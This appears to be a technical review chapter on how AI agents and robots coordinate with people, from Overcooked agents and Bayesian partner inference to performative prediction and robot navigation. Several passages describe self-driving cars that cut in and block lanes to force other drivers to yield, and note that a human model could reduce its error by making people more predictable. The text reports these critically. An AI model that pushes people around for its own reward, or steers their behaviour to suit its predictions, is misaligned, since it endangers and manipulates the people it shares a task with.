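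*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) also introduced kitchens with tomatoes, in which partners who fail to agree can make a mixed soup that earns nothing. An agent that practices in unfamiliar situations can learn to cope with either choice, but it cannot learn which one people tend to make. Strouse and colleagues concede that any method without human data may produce poor partners when people approach a task in ways its scoring would not suggest.

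The 2019 agents are now of historical interest. Gessler and colleagues found that all of them, including the human-aware one, could get stuck even in Cramped Room if a player left plates on several counters. In November 2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, by Zhang, Liang and colleagues, reported that their agent scored highest of six methods in games with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The agent had trained with varied artificial partners in many kitchens, and the 2019 recordings were used only to build simulated partners for testing. None of the other five methods used a human model in training, so the study doesn't show whether one would have helped. The agent did learn to predict its partners, because its training included predicting the next state of the kitchen, which depends on what the partner does. It predicted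 real people's movements better than chance without having trained on any human games.

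## Identifying the partner during play

An agent that has no recordings of a person can still learn about them from how they play. If someone in Coordination Ring starts moving clockwise, they will probably keep going clockwise, and the agent can go the same way. The agent can infer this so quickly only if it already has some idea of how partners differ.

### Learning from the first moves

In the A/B game, matching on A scores 10 and matching on B scores 6. Suppose the AI expects one of two types of partner. An A-type plays A 80 percent of the time, and a B-type plays A 10 percent of the time. The AI starts by treating the two types as equally likely, so it puts the chance that its partner plays A in the first round at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. That is above the 3/8 threshold, so the AI plays A.

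The person plays B. A B-type does this 90 percent of the time and an A-type 20 percent, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the person is a B-type rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

The chance that the person plays A next falls to 0.82 × 0.1 + 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.23, so the AI should switch to B. If the person plays B again, the probability that they are a B-type rises to 0.95.

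An AI that never updated would keep playing A, averaging 8 per round with an A-type and 1 with a B-type, or 4.5 overall. An AI that knew the type from the start would average 8 and 5.4, or 6.7 overall. Knowing the type therefore adds 2.2 per round, and in this game one or two moves are usually enough to identify it.

According to Mirsky and colleagues, Bayesian updating over a list of types is the dominant way to identify teammates in ad hoc teamwork. Some researchers write the types by hand and others learn them from data. One project took them from many students' submissions for an assignment. The method is limited because updating only moves probability between types on the list. If the list had contained only A-types, the AI would have kept expecting A however often the person played B.

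### A population of practice partners

Researchers generate partners automatically because nobody can write out every way of playing Overcooked by hand. This line of work began in 2021 with Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues used to train their agent without human data. The first stage produces their collection of self-play agents at different levels of skill. Agents that train separately develop different habits, and a half-trained agent can stand in for a less skilled player. In the second stage, these partners stay frozen while a new agent trains with them. In each game, the new agent plays with a randomly chosen partner and isn't told which one it has.

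The second stage looks for the way of playing *π* that maximizes

E<sub>*h*∼*P*</sub>[*J*(*π*, *h*)],

where *h* is a partner drawn from the population *P*, and *J*(*π*, *h*) is the average total score when *π* plays with *h*.

The same scene in the kitchen may call for different actions with different partners. An agent that takes in only the present scene has to compromise between them. These agents therefore usually have a memory, in the form of a recurrent network that carries a summary of the game so far from one step to the next. Nobody programs Bayes' rule into the network. Training simply reinforces any use of the partner's past moves that raises the score. (Since the practice partners never change, it does not reinforce attempts to change them.)

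In the study by Strouse and colleagues, people strongly preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the other agents. But the expectation in the formula is an average over artificial partners, and the agent has learned to recognize only the kinds of partner in that population.

### Partners with preferences of their own

All the practice partners in Fictitious Co-Play learned to maximize the game's score, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, by Yu, Gao and colleagues, gives an example from a kitchen called Distant Tomato. Players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but tomato soup takes much more walking. When Yu and colleagues ran Fictitious Co-Play in this kitchen, every agent in the population ended up making only onion soup.

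When a person who preferred tomatoes started a tomato soup, the agent trained with this population would add onions to the pot, producing a mixed soup worth nothing. Its memory did not help because no partner in training had wanted tomatoes.

Yu and colleagues' remedy is hidden-utility self-play, in which some practice partners have preferences that the agent can't see. Each of these partners maximizes a hidden reward, a weighted sum of events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. Yu and colleagues draw the weights at random, train a partner for each set, and discard partners that behave too much alike. The final agent trains with 36 partners, half of them with hidden preferences, and tries to maximize the ordinary score with all of them.

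With a scripted partner that only ever put tomatoes in pots, this agent scored 277.9 on average, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 15.6. The difference was much smaller in a study with 60 volunteers, divided into five groups for five kitchens. In Distant Tomato, the Fictitious Co-Play agent put a wrong ingredient into a partly filled tomato pot 0.37 times on average, against 0.21 for the hidden-preference agent. People may have given up on tomatoes when their partner kept bringing onions. The agents differed more clearly in how often they helped with tomato soup. The hidden-preference agent correctly added a tomato 1.41 times on average, while the Fictitious Co-Play agent never did. When people chose onion soup, the two agents scored about the same (340 and 344), so the ability to help with tomatoes barely affected performance with onions.

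Yu and colleagues also prove that any fixed way of playing is an equilibrium strategy under some hidden reward. Hidden preferences can therefore in principle represent any person who does not adapt, although in practice the method covers only preferences about events that the designer listed.

### More variety, more memory

Zhang and colleagues trained their agent the same way, but varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Its objective is E<sub>*m*,*h*</sub>[*J*(*π*, *h*; *m*)], where *m* is a randomly generated kitchen. The practice partners came from six self-play agents, each saved early, midway and late in training.

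In a simpler game, where two agents had to meet at one of two goals, Zhang and colleagues found that varied environments alone are not enough. With a new partner and new goal locations, an agent trained by self-play across many layouts scored only about half as much as one that also trained with varied partners. In their Overcooked study, each of the 73 participants played one game with each of six agents, in the same kitchen and in random order. The games lasted only 200 timesteps, half the usual length, so an agent had little time to identify its partner. Participants scored highest with the new agent and rated it the most adaptive and the least frustrating.

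An agent that plays with the same person repeatedly can also use what happened in earlier games. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. The transformer adapts to a partner without changing its weights, much as a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

To train the transformer, Wang and colleagues first produced 36 pairs of agents, each consisting of a partner with hidden preferences and an agent that had learned a best response to it. They gave the transformer records of one pair's past games, together with a new situation, and trained it to predict what the best-responding agent would do. With a new partner, the transformer starts with an empty record, which is updated after each game and holds only the five most recent games. Longer records made performance worse, which Wang and colleagues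 attribute to outdated information.

In Coordination Ring, 36 people each played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents, including the transformer. Pairs averaged 63.5 with the transformer, 53.0 with the next best agent and 40.5 with a hidden-preference agent, and 18 of the 36 people chose the transformer as the best partner. It is less clear that they chose it because it adapted. Its average rating for adaptivity was 3.1, against 2.9 for the next best. With artificial partners in the same kitchen, it did no better than the hidden-preference agent (38.3 against 41.1). Its advantage with such partners was much clearer in a version with several recipes, where a partner's preferences matter more and it scored 46.0 against 30.2 for the next best agent.

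A third approach divides the agent into two levels. In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026), a manager follows the partner's play and picks one of up to six skills, and a controller carries out that skill until it is time to choose again. The skills tend to become identical during training, so the agent gets an extra reward for making them differ. The agent trained with 16 partners. With unfamiliar artificial partners, it outscored Fictitious Co-Play in all five original kitchens, for example by 173 to 138 in Cramped Room. With 24 people, it beat an earlier two-level agent by 30 to 75 percent, depending on the kitchen.

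The result with people deserves caution. The same three researchers tested a different extra reward with 19 people in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). The two papers report the same rounded average scores in all five kitchens, for both the new agent and the older one. Two separate experiments are very unlikely to produce ten matching averages, so at most one of these results can count as evidence.

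### Inferring what someone wants to build

A population of practice partners can't include every goal a person might have. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied this problem in a game based on Minecraft, in which an AI assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. The game has more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. It is an assistance game, meaning that both players receive the same reward but only the human knows what earns it.

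The assistant uses a neural network to estimate how likely each type of block is to belong at each position in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, rather than considering whole houses one by one. A correct block adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 1, so, leaving aside later consequences, a block is worth placing only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The network also predicts the person's next action, and the assistant uses both predictions to search ahead for good moves.

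Separating prediction from planning greatly improved results. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn to guess the goal and act on the guess at the same time. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build very little. Its best version built only 7 percent of the house. AssistanceZero built 27 percent and reduced the blocks a simulated person had to place or break, from 200 to 158.

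Sixteen people then built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of five for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero's response to corrections impressed participants. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

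AssistanceZero depended on some human data, since Laidlaw and colleagues based the simulated person on 18 recorded sessions with five people. But it had no recordings of the 16 participants and had not trained on the houses they were building.

### High scores without adaptation

In Minecraft, an assistant that ignores the person can do little beyond digging foundations, but an Overcooked agent can often do well while largely ignoring its partner. In the Counter Circuit layout, for example, either player can fetch onions, cook them and serve the soup alone. An agent that does all this competently will score well with almost anyone, especially if the person adjusts to it.

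Training on a varied population may not prevent this. Suppose one practice partner in ten passes onions across the counter. An agent that cooks alone scores 100 with every partner. An agent that waits at the counter scores 160 with the partner who passes onions and 20 with the others, for an average of 34. An agent that could tell the partners apart immediately would average 106. Adapting is the best policy, but it adds only 6 points, and the agent can discover it only by waiting at the counter, which usually fails.

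In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) looked for cooperation directly by counting hand-overs. A hand-over happens when one player's action makes a later action by the other possible, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. They call the hand-over constructive if the onion ends up contributing to the goal and the players are not just passing it back and forth.

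Researchers paired 36 people with four agents trained on populations of partners, including a Fictitious Co-Play agent and a hidden-preference agent. In Forced Coordination, where nobody can make soup without hand-overs, pairs with more constructive hand-overs scored higher (a correlation of 0.81). In Counter Circuit, where hand-overs are optional, the correlation was only 0.19, and pairs averaged fewer than two constructive hand-overs per game. The agents failed to take up between 70 and 98 percent of the hand-overs that people started, and Fictitious Co-Play did worst.

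In Counter Circuit, Biswas and colleagues also tried a scripted partner that put onions on the counter and left the cooking and serving to the agent. The Fictitious Co-Play and hidden-preference agents never completed a constructive hand-over with this partner, and both scored zero. With people, they averaged 23 and 41 points respectively, presumably because people did some of the cooking themselves.

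These counts miss some kinds of adaptation, such as giving way in a corridor or using the other pot. They can also exaggerate refusals, because a person who puts an onion down just to free their hands appears to be offering it. Yu and colleagues had found that their hidden-preference agent passed onions across the counter more often than the agents it was compared with, but it may still have done so rarely. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues trained three of the methods with an added reward for constructive hand-overs. Hand-overs increased and scores stayed about the same, but the researchers did not test the resulting agents with people.

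Changing the partner while keeping the situation the same tests adaptation more directly. Zhang and colleagues did this with partners at three stages of training and found that their agent's choices depended on the partner in all five kitchens. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent is carrying an onion, the nearer pot holds one onion and the farther pot holds two. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, apparently because it can rely on the partner to add the last onion. With a weak partner, it tends to walk to the farther pot and complete a soup itself.

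Zhang and colleagues could also estimate the partner's skill from the agent's memory, more accurately as the game went on. When they applied the same method to games with people, the estimates loosely matched how experienced the players said they were. The memory seemed to capture a partner's broad skill level better than what that particular partner was about to do.

Wang and colleagues changed the partner partway through a series of games, with no signal to their transformer. The transformer needed between one and six games to reach its usual score with the new partner. Both partners had fixed preferences, so it had time to adapt. It might not adapt fast enough to a person who changes their approach every couple of games.

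## What goes wrong when the human adapts back

Most of the partners these agents trained with kept the same habits whatever the agent did, but people often change theirs in response. Someone who keeps bumping into a partner in a corridor will try the other side, and if the partner switches at the same moment, they bump again. An AI that adapts to what a person just did can be wrong because the person has adapted too.

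### Two partners who both give way

Suppose the AI has just played A in the A/B game and the person has just played B, so both got 0. A player who expects the other to repeat their last move should copy that move. The result of the next round depends on who copies.

| Who adapts | Next rounds (AI's move first) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the AI copies** | BB, BB, BB, ... | They match after one round and get 6 each time |
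| **Only the person copies** | AA, AA, AA, ... | They match after one round and get 10 each time |
| **Both copy** | BA, AB, BA, ... | They swap forever and get 0 |
| **Each switches with probability 1/2 until they match** | Varies | They match after two rounds on average, equally often on A and on B |

When both players copy each other, each predicts that the other will stay put, but both keep moving. The same rule works perfectly if only one of them uses it. One-sided adaptation therefore helps partly by breaking the symmetry, since one player stays and the other moves. That benefit disappears once the person starts adjusting too.

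Chance can also break the symmetry. If each player tosses a coin after a mismatch, they match in the next round whenever exactly one of them switches, which has a probability of 1/2. Coin-tossing is slower than one-sided copying, but half the time it leads to A. Over the next four rounds, an AI that copies a person who stays with B earns 24, while two coin-tossers average 24.5 and pull further ahead after that. (The planners that got stuck in Overcooked lacked this kind of randomness.)

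More generally, let *a* be the probability that the AI switches after a mismatch and *h* the probability that the person does. They match in the next round with probability *a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*). The AI matches soonest by always switching if *h* is below 1/2 and by always staying if *h* is above 1/2. With a person who switches 80 percent of the time, the AI has an 80 percent chance of matching if it stays and a 20 percent chance if it switches. The AI therefore needs some estimate of how willing the person is to adapt, because adapting to an accommodating partner makes a match less likely.

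Robots and pedestrians can have the same problem. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) describes a "reciprocal dance" in which the robot fails to predict a person's movement and surprises them, the person reacts unpredictably, and the two briefly swing back and forth.

The swap requires both players to move at once, which doesn't happen in many tasks. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) reports an online study in which 234 people split a set of targets with a simulated robot. One version of the robot kept to its original plan, so the person had to adapt. Another replanned each time the person reached a target. Teams finished significantly faster with the robot that replanned, even though the people could also adapt to it.

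A longer memory can help too. In fictitious play, a player best-responds to the partner's whole record instead of just the last move. After two mismatches in the A/B game, each player has seen the other play A once and B once. Each therefore estimates a 1/2 chance that the other will play A, which is above the 3/8 threshold, so both play A. This works only because A has the higher payoff. If the payoffs were equal, the threshold would be 1/2, and two players who repeat their last move whenever the record is tied would keep mismatching.

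### Retraining on people who have changed

A slower version of the cycle can occur between an AI and a whole population. A developer fits a human model to recorded play and releases an AI trained with it. People who play with the AI change their habits, so the developer records new games and refits the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this loop for any prediction that influences what it predicts.

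Let *θ* stand for the model's parameters and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that people produce while that model is in use. Each retraining chooses

*θ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = argmin<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>*z*∼*D*(*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>)</sub>[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)],

where ℓ measures the error on a data point *z*. The new model is the best fit to people as the previous model left them. A model is performatively stable if retraining gives the same model back.

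When people adapt to a model's predictions, there may be no stable model. Suppose an app predicts whether a road will be jammed, and drivers avoid the road if the app puts the chance at 1/2 or more. If the app predicts a jam, the road stays clear. After retraining on that data, the app predicts a clear road, and the road jams. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, in which retraining produces predictions that alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

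They prove that retraining settles under three conditions:

- The loss is *γ*-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at a rate of at least *γ* around its minimum, so there is one clear best fit.
- The loss is *β*-jointly smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at most *β* times as fast as the parameters or the data do.
- The data are *ε*-sensitive, meaning that a change of size *x* in the parameters shifts the distribution by at most *εx*. The measure of this shift is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

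If *ε* < *γ*/*β*, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most *εβ*/*γ*. When the model predicts a single number and the loss is the squared error, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so the condition is *ε* < 1, which means people have to move by less than the prediction did.

Suppose people play B with probability 0.3 + 0.5*p* when the model predicts probability *p*. A model that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.75, then 0.675, then 0.6375, halving its distance from the stable value of 0.6 each time. If people instead play B with probability 1 − *p*, the model swings between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

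Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. The convexity condition excludes most neural networks, including the clones trained on Overcooked games. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some non-convex losses by changing the assumption about how the data respond.

The sensitivity condition is harder to meet for an AI that best-responds, because its behavior changes abruptly. In the A/B game, the AI plays A if its model puts the chance of B at 62 percent and B if the model puts it at 63 percent. People react to what the AI does, so a tiny change in the model can produce a large change in their behavior. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can quickly become unstable when the data respond in jumps like this.

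Even when retraining settles, the stable model need not have the lowest error. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a coin flip from a visible feature, and its prediction biases the coin further in the predicted direction. If the feature's effect has strength *μ* and the prediction's effect has strength *ε*, the stable parameter is *μ*/(1 − *ε*), but the one with the lowest error is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*). With both strengths at 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. The probabilities from the lowest-error model are slightly too extreme, but they make the coin less random and so easier to predict, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. A human model could reduce its error in the same way, by making people more predictable.

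The gap between the stable model and the best one is small when people respond weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it is at most 2*Lε*/*γ*, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the data. But the "best" model here is the most accurate one, which may not earn the most. Suppose a developer fits a model to a population that plays B 90 percent of the time. The AI plays B, people learn that A never works, and everyone plays B in the next recordings. The new model makes no errors, so it is stable and as accurate as possible, yet every pair keeps earning 6. If half the original players had chosen A, the AI would have played A and the same process would have led every pair to earn 10.

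The theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data no matter when the developer releases it. But people who remember earlier versions of the AI may respond differently if the same model is released again.

### Partners that no learner can handle

An AI that plays with one person over many rounds could try to learn how that person adapts. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learning method is guaranteed to succeed at this.

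In this setting, a learner named Alice and a partner named Bob play the same matrix game infinitely many times. Alice knows the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, but not Bob's strategy, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. Her score is her long-run average payoff. Her regret is the average she would have earned by following the best strategy on a fixed list from the start, minus her actual average. In the proof, each strategy on the list plays one action forever.

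Some partners make the problem hopeless simply because they never forgive a wrong move. Bob might cooperate as long as Alice plays action 1, and switch permanently to a mediocre safe action if she ever plays anything else. Another Bob might do the same with action 2. Alice can't know which Bob she faces before her first move, so she may lose his cooperation for good.

Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider only forgiving partners, whom they call open-ended. A partner is open-ended if, for each strategy on the list, committing to it from now on brings Alice the same long-run average whatever happened before. In the theorem, "all adaptive partners" means all open-ended partners. The definition doesn't limit how long Bob takes to adjust, whereas earlier guarantees for learning algorithms relied on such a limit.

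Fictitious play shows why the limit matters. Suppose a person in the A/B game weighs all past rounds equally and has seen the AI play B 100 times. The AI would have to play A 61 times before A made up more than 3/8 of the record and the person switched. After 1,000 rounds of B, it would have to play A 601 times. The person always switches eventually, but the AI can't know in advance how many rounds of A would be a fair trial.

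The theorem states that for any *N* of at least 3, there is a game with *N* actions per player in which every learning algorithm has some open-ended partner that leaves it with a regret of at least

½[(*N* − 2)/*N* − *δ*]²,

where *δ* can be any number between 0 and (*N* − 2)/*N*. With three actions and a very small *δ*, that is about 0.06. With many actions it approaches 1/2. The partner depends on the algorithm, so the theorem doesn't describe a single partner that defeats every learner. It also doesn't cover the A/B game, which has only two actions.

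Adding a third action, C, is enough to see how the proof works. Let every match pay 1 and every mismatch 0.

Suppose Alice tries each of three actions for 100 rounds and then commits to the one that did best. Bob plays at random for those 300 rounds, so each action earns about 1/3 per round and her choice comes down to luck. At least one action, say C, has no more than a one-in-three chance of being chosen. After those rounds, Bob plays C whenever Alice's last move was C, and otherwise plays at random. Committing to C would have earned her 1 per round in the long run, but with probability at least two-thirds she has committed to A or B, and she averages 1/3 per round from then on.

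Alice could avoid this by never settling. She might test A for 100 rounds, B for 200, C for 400, and so on. But Bob knows her schedule. He plays at random and would start to match her only once she had kept to one action for longer than the schedule allows. She always switches before then, so she averages 1/3 per round, although sticking with any of the three actions would eventually have given her 1 per round.

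Some algorithms might either settle or explore forever, depending on chance. Against these, Bob uses whichever of the two strategies does more damage.

This Bob is a strange partner, because he plays at random for hundreds of rounds in a game where any matching choice would succeed, and he has to know Alice's algorithm in detail. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every forgiving partner, but it doesn't imply that an AI will fail with ordinary people. If Alice's algorithm isn't guaranteed to settle, Bob's strategy may even be one that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

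To avoid this problem, they suggest considering only partners who adapt for a reason, and they sketch two versions of this restriction. In the first, Bob uses the simplest program that best-responds to his beliefs about Alice. If he is certain that Alice will always play action 1, he has no reason to include a rule that punishes her for doing anything else, but if he thinks she might play either action, he can still sensibly wait to see which she plays. The second version caps Bob's level of reasoning, with level 0 now covering every fixed strategy. The cap might exclude strategies that don't make sense against any plausible Alice.

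Loftin and Oliehoek don't show that any algorithm succeeds under either restriction. Both restrictions would also make one-sided adaptation less attractive, because the AI's designer would have to assume something about what the human believes about the AI.

### Robots that freeze and cars that push in

Engineers who build machines that move among people have to make some assumption about how people will react. Two well-known designs made opposite ones.

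| | The person as a moving obstacle | The person as a follower |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumed reaction to the machine** | None | The best response to whatever the machine plans |
| **Typical behavior** | Waits, or takes long detours | Cuts in and expects others to make room |
| **Cost if the assumption is wrong** | The machine misses gaps that people would have opened | The machine may collide with someone who doesn't yield |

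When a cautious robot moves through a crowd and its surroundings become complex enough, its planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. An obvious remedy is to predict each pedestrian's movements more accurately, because uncertainty about where everyone will be grows quickly as the robot predicts further ahead.

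Trautman and Krause argued that predicting people's paths can't be enough. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel reproduce the argument that the paths people are about to take in a dense crowd may leave no gap wide enough for the robot, so even perfect predictions of those paths would leave it with nowhere to go. Pedestrians get through because others shift to make room for them, but a robot can't plan for this if its predictions leave out its own effect on people.

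Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Their robot completed 488 six-meter runs over about three months. Its cooperative planner estimated the likely paths of the robot and the people together, and gave a low probability to any combination of paths in which any two came too close. The robot then followed its own path from the most probable combination. If it came within a meter of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

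The planner that predicted people's movements independently of the robot was unsafe in 63 percent of its 126 runs, compared with 19 percent of 108 runs for the cooperative planner. A simpler cooperative planner, which lacked detailed predictions of where people were heading, was unsafe in 28 percent of 89 runs. The independent planner had those predictions and was still much less safe, so modeling cooperation mattered more than forecasting each person's movements well. A fourth planner, which slowed down for anyone in its way, was always safe but came to a halt when the crowd was denser than about 0.55 people per square meter.

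Part of the difference may come from the hardware. The independent planner tended to creep along the walls, where the robot didn't steer precisely enough to avoid collisions. Even the cooperative planners consistently failed above 0.8 people per square meter. And people didn't always use their influence to help. One diner noticed that the robot was turning on the spot to look for a clear path, and kept stepping in front of it.

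Self-driving cars had a similar problem with caution. Cars that treat other drivers as obstacles may never manage to merge onto a highway. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave their car a second-order model of the other driver. If *r* is the car's plan and *h* the driver's, the car assumes that the driver will choose

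*h*(*r*) = argmax<sub>*h*</sub> *R*<sub>H</sub>(*r*, *h*),

and picks the plan *r* that maximizes *R*<sub>C</sub>(*r*, *h*(*r*)). Here *R*<sub>C</sub> is the car's reward and *R*<sub>H</sub> is the driver's, which Sadigh and colleagues estimated from human driving. The car leads and the driver follows. It carries out only the first step of its plan, then observes the driver and plans again.

Nobody programmed the resulting maneuvers. The car merged in front of a driver, predicting that they would brake, whereas a car that treated the driver as an obstacle merged behind them. It blocked two lanes to move someone into a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first. According to Dragan, a study with people in a driving simulator suggested that the car earned significantly more reward this way than by treating drivers as obstacles.

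That reward is the car's own, so the result doesn't show that the drivers were better off. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) proposes also judging such cars by how they affect the people around them, including how safe those people feel and how hard they have to work. The proposed baseline is encounters between human drivers.

The 2010 paper on freezing warned, in a passage that Trautman and Patel reproduce, that a robot that expects everyone to give way would be obnoxious and potentially dangerous. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) makes a similar criticism of cars that treat a human driver as a pure follower. Such a car assumes that the driver can foresee the car's path, which is realistic only a very short way ahead, and will treat that path as settled rather than try to influence it. This can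 make the car drive too aggressively.

*Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021) points out that leader-follower models rely on a common understanding of who leads, so a car that plans this way depends on the driver's view of the situation. If the driver also believes they are the leader, neither yields. This mirrors the swap in the A/B game, where both yield, but on a road the result is a crash instead of a wasted round.

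In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) relaxed their own model by assuming that drivers respond only approximately optimally. Their car estimates a driver's style and attentiveness as it drives, partly by probing, for example by inching forward at an intersection to see whether it can go. Probing gave significantly better estimates than watching passively. If the other driver doesn't yield, the car has moved only a short way and can still stop.

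## Estimating how willing the human is to adapt

A robot that shares a task with a person can test how willing that person is to adapt, much as a car tests other drivers by inching forward at an intersection. The robot starts doing the task its own way, watches whether the person follows, and then either keeps leading or switches to the person's way. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues modeled this mathematically in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*.

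In one example, a person and a robot named HERB carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that HERB faces either the door or the room. Facing the door is better because HERB's sensor points forward, but the person may not know this and may start turning the table the other way. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

Nikolaidis and colleagues call their approach mutual adaptation because either partner may change. It is still one-sided adaptation, though, because only the robot plans with a model of its partner. The robot's second-order model has one unknown number, the person's adaptability, which the robot must estimate as they work together.

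### The bounded-memory adaptation model

The model describes the person in three steps and the robot in a fourth.

1. There are a few modes, which are complete ways for the pair to do the task. Turning the table clockwise is one mode and turning it counterclockwise is another.
2. The person remembers only the last *k* steps. They take the robot's mode to be the one it followed most often in those steps, and their own mode is the one they followed most often themselves.
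3. If the two modes differ, the person switches to the robot's mode at the next step with probability *a*, their adaptability, and otherwise keeps to their own. Someone with *a* = 0 never switches, and someone with *a* = 1 switches at once.
4. The robot doesn't know *a*. It assigns a probability to each of five values and updates these by Bayes' rule after each move.

The first disagreement doesn't show how willing the person is to adapt, because they haven't yet seen what the robot is doing. After that, each refusal to switch makes it more likely that their willingness is low.

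| | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.25 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.75 | *a* = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| **After one refusal** | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| **After two refusals** | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |
| **If the person switches at once** | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

The robot then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, taking into account what it will learn from how the person responds. This is a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the robot can see part of the situation (the table's angle and the recent moves) but must infer the rest (the person's adaptability). The table task has only 3,670 states, so a computer can work out a good plan in advance.

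The length of the memory matters. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, describe a pilot study with 30 people in which the robot assumed a memory length of *k* = 1. In 23 percent of cases, the human and the robot switched back and forth like pedestrians trying to pass each other in a narrow street.

Suppose the robot starts on A and the person on B, and then both give way at once, so the robot plays B and the person plays A. The person then goes back to B. A robot with a one-step memory sees the person switch from A to B, the option it has just played, and concludes that the person is adaptable. It returns to A and keeps playing it, although the person has only gone back to their old habit. With a three-step memory (*k* = 3), the robot can see that the person has mostly played B, so it gives way. Nikolaidis and colleagues used *k*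 = 3 in their main experiment.

### When leading pays

The A/B game shows how adaptable a person must be for an AI to benefit from leading. Suppose the person starts on B and the pair will play *N* rounds. An AI that follows them earns 6*N*. An AI that insists on A earns nothing in the first round, and after each mismatch the person switches to A with probability *a*. Once they switch, both players stay on A.

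Round *t* is a mismatch only if the person has already refused *t* − 1 times, which has probability (1 − *a*)<sup>*t*−1</sup>. Adding these probabilities over *N* rounds gives the expected number of mismatches:

(1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*N*</sup>)/*a*.

Insisting therefore earns 10 times (*N* minus this number) on average.

| Adaptability | Rounds needed for leading to beat following |
|---|---|
| **1** | 3 |
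| **0.5** | 5 |
| **0.25** | 10 |
| **0.1** | 23 |
| **0** | Never |

At *a* = 0.5, leading earns 30.6 over five rounds and following earns 30. At *a* = 0.1, leading takes 23 rounds to get ahead, earning 138.9 to following's 138. Leading needs roughly 2.5/*a* rounds to get ahead, because the expected number of mismatches approaches 1/*a* in a long game.

An AI that doesn't know *a* can run a short trial. Suppose half of all people have *a* = 1, the other half *a* = 0, and the game lasts ten rounds. Always following earns 60. Always insisting earns 90 with the first group and nothing with the second, for an average of 45. An AI that plays A twice and gives way if the person still plays B in the second round earns 90 with the first group and 48 with the second, for an average of 69. With these odds, the trial earns more on average than always following in any game of at least six rounds. If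 only one person in ten is adaptable, the game has to last at least 30 rounds.

A robot may have less time than this. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), the better way of carrying the table earned 20 points and the worse way 15, and the reward shrank by 10 percent with each time step. After two lost steps, the better way is worth 16.2 points, which is still more than the worse way earns with no delay. After three, it is worth 14.6, which is less.

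### Experiments with tables and bottles

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa tested the model online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. To make the worse goal attractive, they told participants that the table was already turned slightly toward it, and they kept only the participants who chose that goal.

One group worked with a robot that always turned the table toward the better goal. Another worked with a cross-trained robot, which swapped roles with the person for a round to learn their preference and then followed it. The third worked with the robot that estimated adaptability. In this third group, 57 percent of people switched to the better goal, compared with 26 percent of those who worked with the cross-trained robot (p = .036).

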